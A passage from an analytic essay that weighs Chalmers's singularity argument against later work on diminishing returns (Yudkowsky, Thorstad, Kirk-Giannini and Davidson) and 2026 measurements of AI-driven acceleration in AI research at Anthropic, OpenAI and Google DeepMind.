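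The Tier 4 score does not by itself show that AI has passed the human level, because mathematicians wrote the problems and knew the answers. Research results are better evidence. Aaronson (2026) notes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic proved the generalized Riemann hypothesis shortly before it proved that VP and VNP differ, a conjecture open since the 1970s. Outside mathematics, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of the levels in a test of unfamiliar interactive tasks.

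These results make it hard to deny that machine learning can be extended far enough to surpass humans in some demanding kinds of thinking. AI+ requires more, since Chalmers defines it by overall intelligence, but the extension premise looks much more plausible than it did in 2012.

The Tier 4 scores are much weaker evidence about the amplification premise. A score cannot rise above 100 percent, so Tier 4 can no longer measure improvement. Scores on harder problems still have plenty of room to rise. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom tested five AI models on 68 problems that no one had solved as of August 2026, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra scored 3 percent.

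The scores also do not show whether the gains in ability are growing or shrinking. A rise from 38 percent to 98 percent could come from a small gain in ability if many Tier 4 problems are about equally hard, but it would require a large gain if their difficulty varies widely. And a mathematics test does not measure how good a system is at designing its successor.

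## What does later work say about diminishing returns?

The proportionality thesis got little attention in the 2012 symposium but has become central to the later debate. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) quotes Chalmers's statement of the thesis and treats it as a question about returns on investment. He asks how much more a system improves each time it uses an improvement in its own design to help produce the next one.

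Yudkowsky illustrates the point with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. The reaction depended on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produced through fission. It dies away if k is below 1 and grows exponentially if k is above 1. Fermi's reactor had a k of only 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. It took that long because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons emerged after a delay. Without the delay, the same k would have doubled the output every tenth of a second. A self-improving AI would also face delays whenever it had to wait for new chips or a long training run.

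Fermi could calculate in advance when his pile would start, but Yudkowsky grants that nobody can do the same for intelligence. His argument for a high return is that human evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. This is some evidence that building better minds does not get sharply harder just below the human level, but natural selection did not become more intelligent along the way, so it is not evidence about what better designers could do.

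### Thorstad's case that growth will slow

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that the returns will fall. Like McDermott, he does not rest his case on denying human-level AI. He grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level, but he disputes the growth that comes afterwards. He takes the singularity hypothesis to mean that the intelligence of self-improving machines will grow at an accelerating rate, and will keep growing until machines orders of magnitude more intelligent than people control humanity's future.

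The strength of this claim depends on what "accelerating" means. Exponential growth accelerates in absolute terms, since each year adds more than the last, but its percentage rate is constant and may be low. At 2 percent a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold. Most writers on the subject therefore mean hyperbolic growth, which approaches infinity at a definite date. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

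Chalmers's argument needs much less than hyperbolic growth. If AI++ means 100 times human intelligence, growth at a steady rate of about 17 percent a year would reach it in thirty years. Thorstad's remarks about how extreme hyperbolic growth is therefore count more against Bostrom than against Chalmers. So does his demand for extraordinary evidence, because Chalmers's claim is less extraordinary.

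But Chalmers does need the growth to last through a hundredfold rise, and Thorstad's main point is that fast growth often stops. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and in a well-known model from 1960 it became infinite by 2026. Thorstad cites a United Nations projection that it will level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

Thorstad expects intelligence to follow a similar course, mainly because good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a deep pond, where the easiest fish are caught first. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. Research productivity in computer chips fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. He thinks replacing human researchers with AI would not solve this, because the difficulty comes from the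 problems themselves.

He adds that a single slow component can hold back a whole process. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of an algorithm's work but not the remaining tenth, the algorithm can never run more than ten times as fast. Hardware also runs into physical limits, since the best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom.

Thorstad's last reason is that intelligence seems to grow more slowly than the computing power behind it. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, yet few people would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. In chess and Go, exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in players' ratings.

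The chess and Go evidence is weaker than it looks because the ratings are logarithmic. On the usual chess scale, a 400-point lead means odds of about ten to one, and an 800-point lead about a hundred to one. If a program's rating rises by the same amount every year, its odds against a fixed opponent multiply by the same factor every year. Its ability grows linearly if measured by rating but exponentially if measured by odds, which is the problem of scale that Chalmers acknowledged in 2010.

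Thorstad's criticism of Chalmers's own evidence is harder to answer. The comparison between Turing and an average person comes from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries remained, so it is the wrong place to look for diminishing returns. Thorstad also accuses Chalmers of conflating intelligence with design capacity. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, but they did not design computers.

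Chalmers can drop the word "intelligence" and speak only of design capacity, as his argument about G allows. But then the Turing example must show that a small advantage in design capacity led to a machine with much more of it. Turing's machines may not have been able to design anything, and his advantage may not have been small. The example therefore gives the thesis almost no support, although the thesis may still be true.

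### Falling productivity and rising effort

Thorstad notes that even some models of explosive growth assume that research productivity falls. If each discovery takes more work than the last, progress slows when the amount of work stays the same, but it may speed up if the discoveries themselves increase the amount of work that gets done.

The philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, make this reply in *Rebooting the Singularity*. They distinguish two versions of the singularity hypothesis. The strong version depends on the kind of growth assumptions that Thorstad attacks. The weak version claims only a period of rapid progress once AI systems can contribute to AI research. They argue that the weak version is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for safety. They also argue that evidence from machine learning makes even the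 strong growth assumptions plausible.

Retreating to the weak version helps Chalmers less than it helps people who worry about safety. A few years of very fast progress could produce AI+ but stop well short of AI++, and McDermott could accept that outcome.

The argument about strong growth depends on a number called r, which measures the returns to research. Each time cumulative research effort doubles, the efficiency of AI software doubles r times. More efficient software can run more AI researchers on the same chips. If AI systems do all the research, the stock of chips is fixed, and twice as many AI researchers do twice as much work, then progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1.

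If r is 0.5, for example, doubling efficiency requires two doublings of total effort, so each doubling of efficiency takes four times as much work as the one before. The AI workforce has only doubled, so the work takes twice as long. If r is 2, the work for each doubling of efficiency grows by a factor of only about 1.4, so the doubled workforce finishes each one sooner than the last.

| r | Each doubling of efficiency, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings if the first takes a year |
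|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29% shorter | 3.3 years |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 6.3 years |
| 1 | same length | 10 years |
| 0.8 | 19% longer | about 25 years |
| 0.5 | twice as long | 1,023 years |

Small differences in r matter a great deal. Ten doublings take four times as long when r is 0.8 as when it is 1.2, and an estimate of r would have to be quite precise to tell those cases apart. In every row of the table, including those where progress speeds up, each doubling takes more work than the last, so Thorstad's evidence that ideas get harder to find is compatible with all of them.

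His chip example even suggests a high r. At one doubling every two years, chip capacity doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014. Research productivity fell eighteen-fold over that period, so the industry had to increase its yearly research effort about eighteen-fold to keep up the pace, which is a little over four doublings. If total past effort grew in the same proportion, r was about 5. Chip progress still did not explode, because better chips did not do the research that led to the next ones. The chip example shows that r can be far above 1 even when research productivity falls steeply, though it does not tell us the value of r for AI software.

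One weakness of the model is that twice as many AI researchers may not do twice as much work, because of Ord's stepping-on-toes effect and because copies of one system share its blind spots. If research output grew only with the square root of the number of copies, r would have to exceed 2 for progress to speed up. In the model's favour, every copy of a good AI researcher is as good as the original, whereas a company that keeps hiring people must eventually settle for less talented ones.

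AI researchers also need computing power for experiments. With a fixed stock of chips, they could have to wait their turn, which is the kind of bottleneck Thorstad describes.

There is also no reason for r to stay constant. It could start at 2 and fall below 1 as the easier improvements run out, so that progress first accelerates and then slows. Even with r below 1, efficiency can still grow without bound, though very slowly. The limit McDermott described requires r to keep falling towards zero.

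### Measurements from 2026

In the autumn of 2026, several organisations published evidence on whether AI is already speeding up AI research. The most detailed outside study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about fifteen employees.

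METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score per model. Since October 2025 the scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). After considering other evidence, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

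METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR had no decisive evidence for this figure and that Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. If the guess is right and the pace has doubled, other causes alone would have raised it to about 1.2 times the old rate. Outsiders cannot fully check the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

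Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the acceleration fell to 1.4 times when METR included models from all developers. To explain the gap, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier progress may have been faster than its index showed, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist offers a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, pointing out that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed, but in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. AI agents were not yet good enough to have caused this. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* likewise finds an acceleration that seems to coincide with the arrival of reasoning models. Anthropic's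 speed-up in late 2025 might then be a delayed version of the same effect.

This fits METR's view that factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. It is harder to explain why the pace has stayed up since. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that newer, unreleased models led METR to consider a lasting change more plausible than a one-time jump. But nostalgebraist also describes a lasting change at OpenAI, so evidence of one does not settle which of the two explanations is right.

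OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on November 18, 2026, measures the work the company's agents do. In October, the agents completed without help an estimated 46 percent of the research tasks given to them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. They succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. The increase in completed tasks since March is large, but researchers choose which tasks to hand over, and that choice affects the success rate.

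Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up. According to the news site Decrypt's account of Google's October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate even though AI wrote most of its production code. A person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. The new model scored above the trend, and Google attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

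However, The News International reported that in an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in the lab's recent gains. Both statements can be true, since AI could contribute a good deal to progress without pushing it above the old trend. But a remark in an interview is weaker evidence than a measured trend, and the October finding suggests that AI can write most of a company's code without making its models improve any faster.

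### Why faster research is not yet proportionality

The proportionality thesis compares a designer with the systems it can design. At all three companies, the designer is a large organisation of people and AI systems with a growing supply of chips. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but steady growth in computing power still produces some of the progress each year. A new model may be better because more computing power or more staff went into it, rather than because its designers were more capable. Brinsa reports that one Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor behind the speed-up.

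Individual speed is an even poorer guide to how fast models improve. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the best internal model made them, on average, about 12 times faster at their own work, while METR found that the models were improving about twice as fast. METR gave the polls little weight, but if they were accurate, the gap would fit Thorstad's point about bottlenecks. If 55 percent of a process becomes 12 times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole process becomes about twice as fast. Even if that 55 percent took no time at all, the whole process would be only about 2.2 times as fast.

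Researchers may keep removing bottlenecks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year, but a year is much shorter than the decades Chalmers allows for reaching AI++.

A more basic problem is that the index does not measure intelligence in Chalmers's sense. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on Anthropic's version, explains that a statistical model places AI systems and tests on a common scale of difficulty. The zero point on such scales is set by convention. A rise from 100 to 110 looks like a 10 percent gain, but if zero were set 50 points higher, the same two models would score 50 and 60, a 20 percent gain. So we cannot use the index to determine whether a designer that is 10 percent more intelligent builds a successor that is another 10 percent more intelligent.

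METR's ratio of 1.9 avoids this problem because it compares the slopes of two stretches of a line, which moving the zero does not affect. But stretching one part of the scale would change the ratio. When METR varied its assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the ratio ranged from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

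The best models are also becoming too capable for these tests to measure, as happened with FrontierMath. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in a separate METR test, which made it hard to tell how much better it was than its predecessors. The newsletter adds that such tests use well-defined tasks that are easy to check. Much of AI research is different, because someone has to decide which experiments are worth running and what to conclude from the results.

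A direct test would be to give successive AI systems the same chips, data and time, have each design a successor without human help, and compare the results. It would take several generations to tell whether the gains kept pace or shrank. Developers could try this with small models, but METR found that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. With the most capable models, the results would therefore still depend on human work as much as on the AI's.
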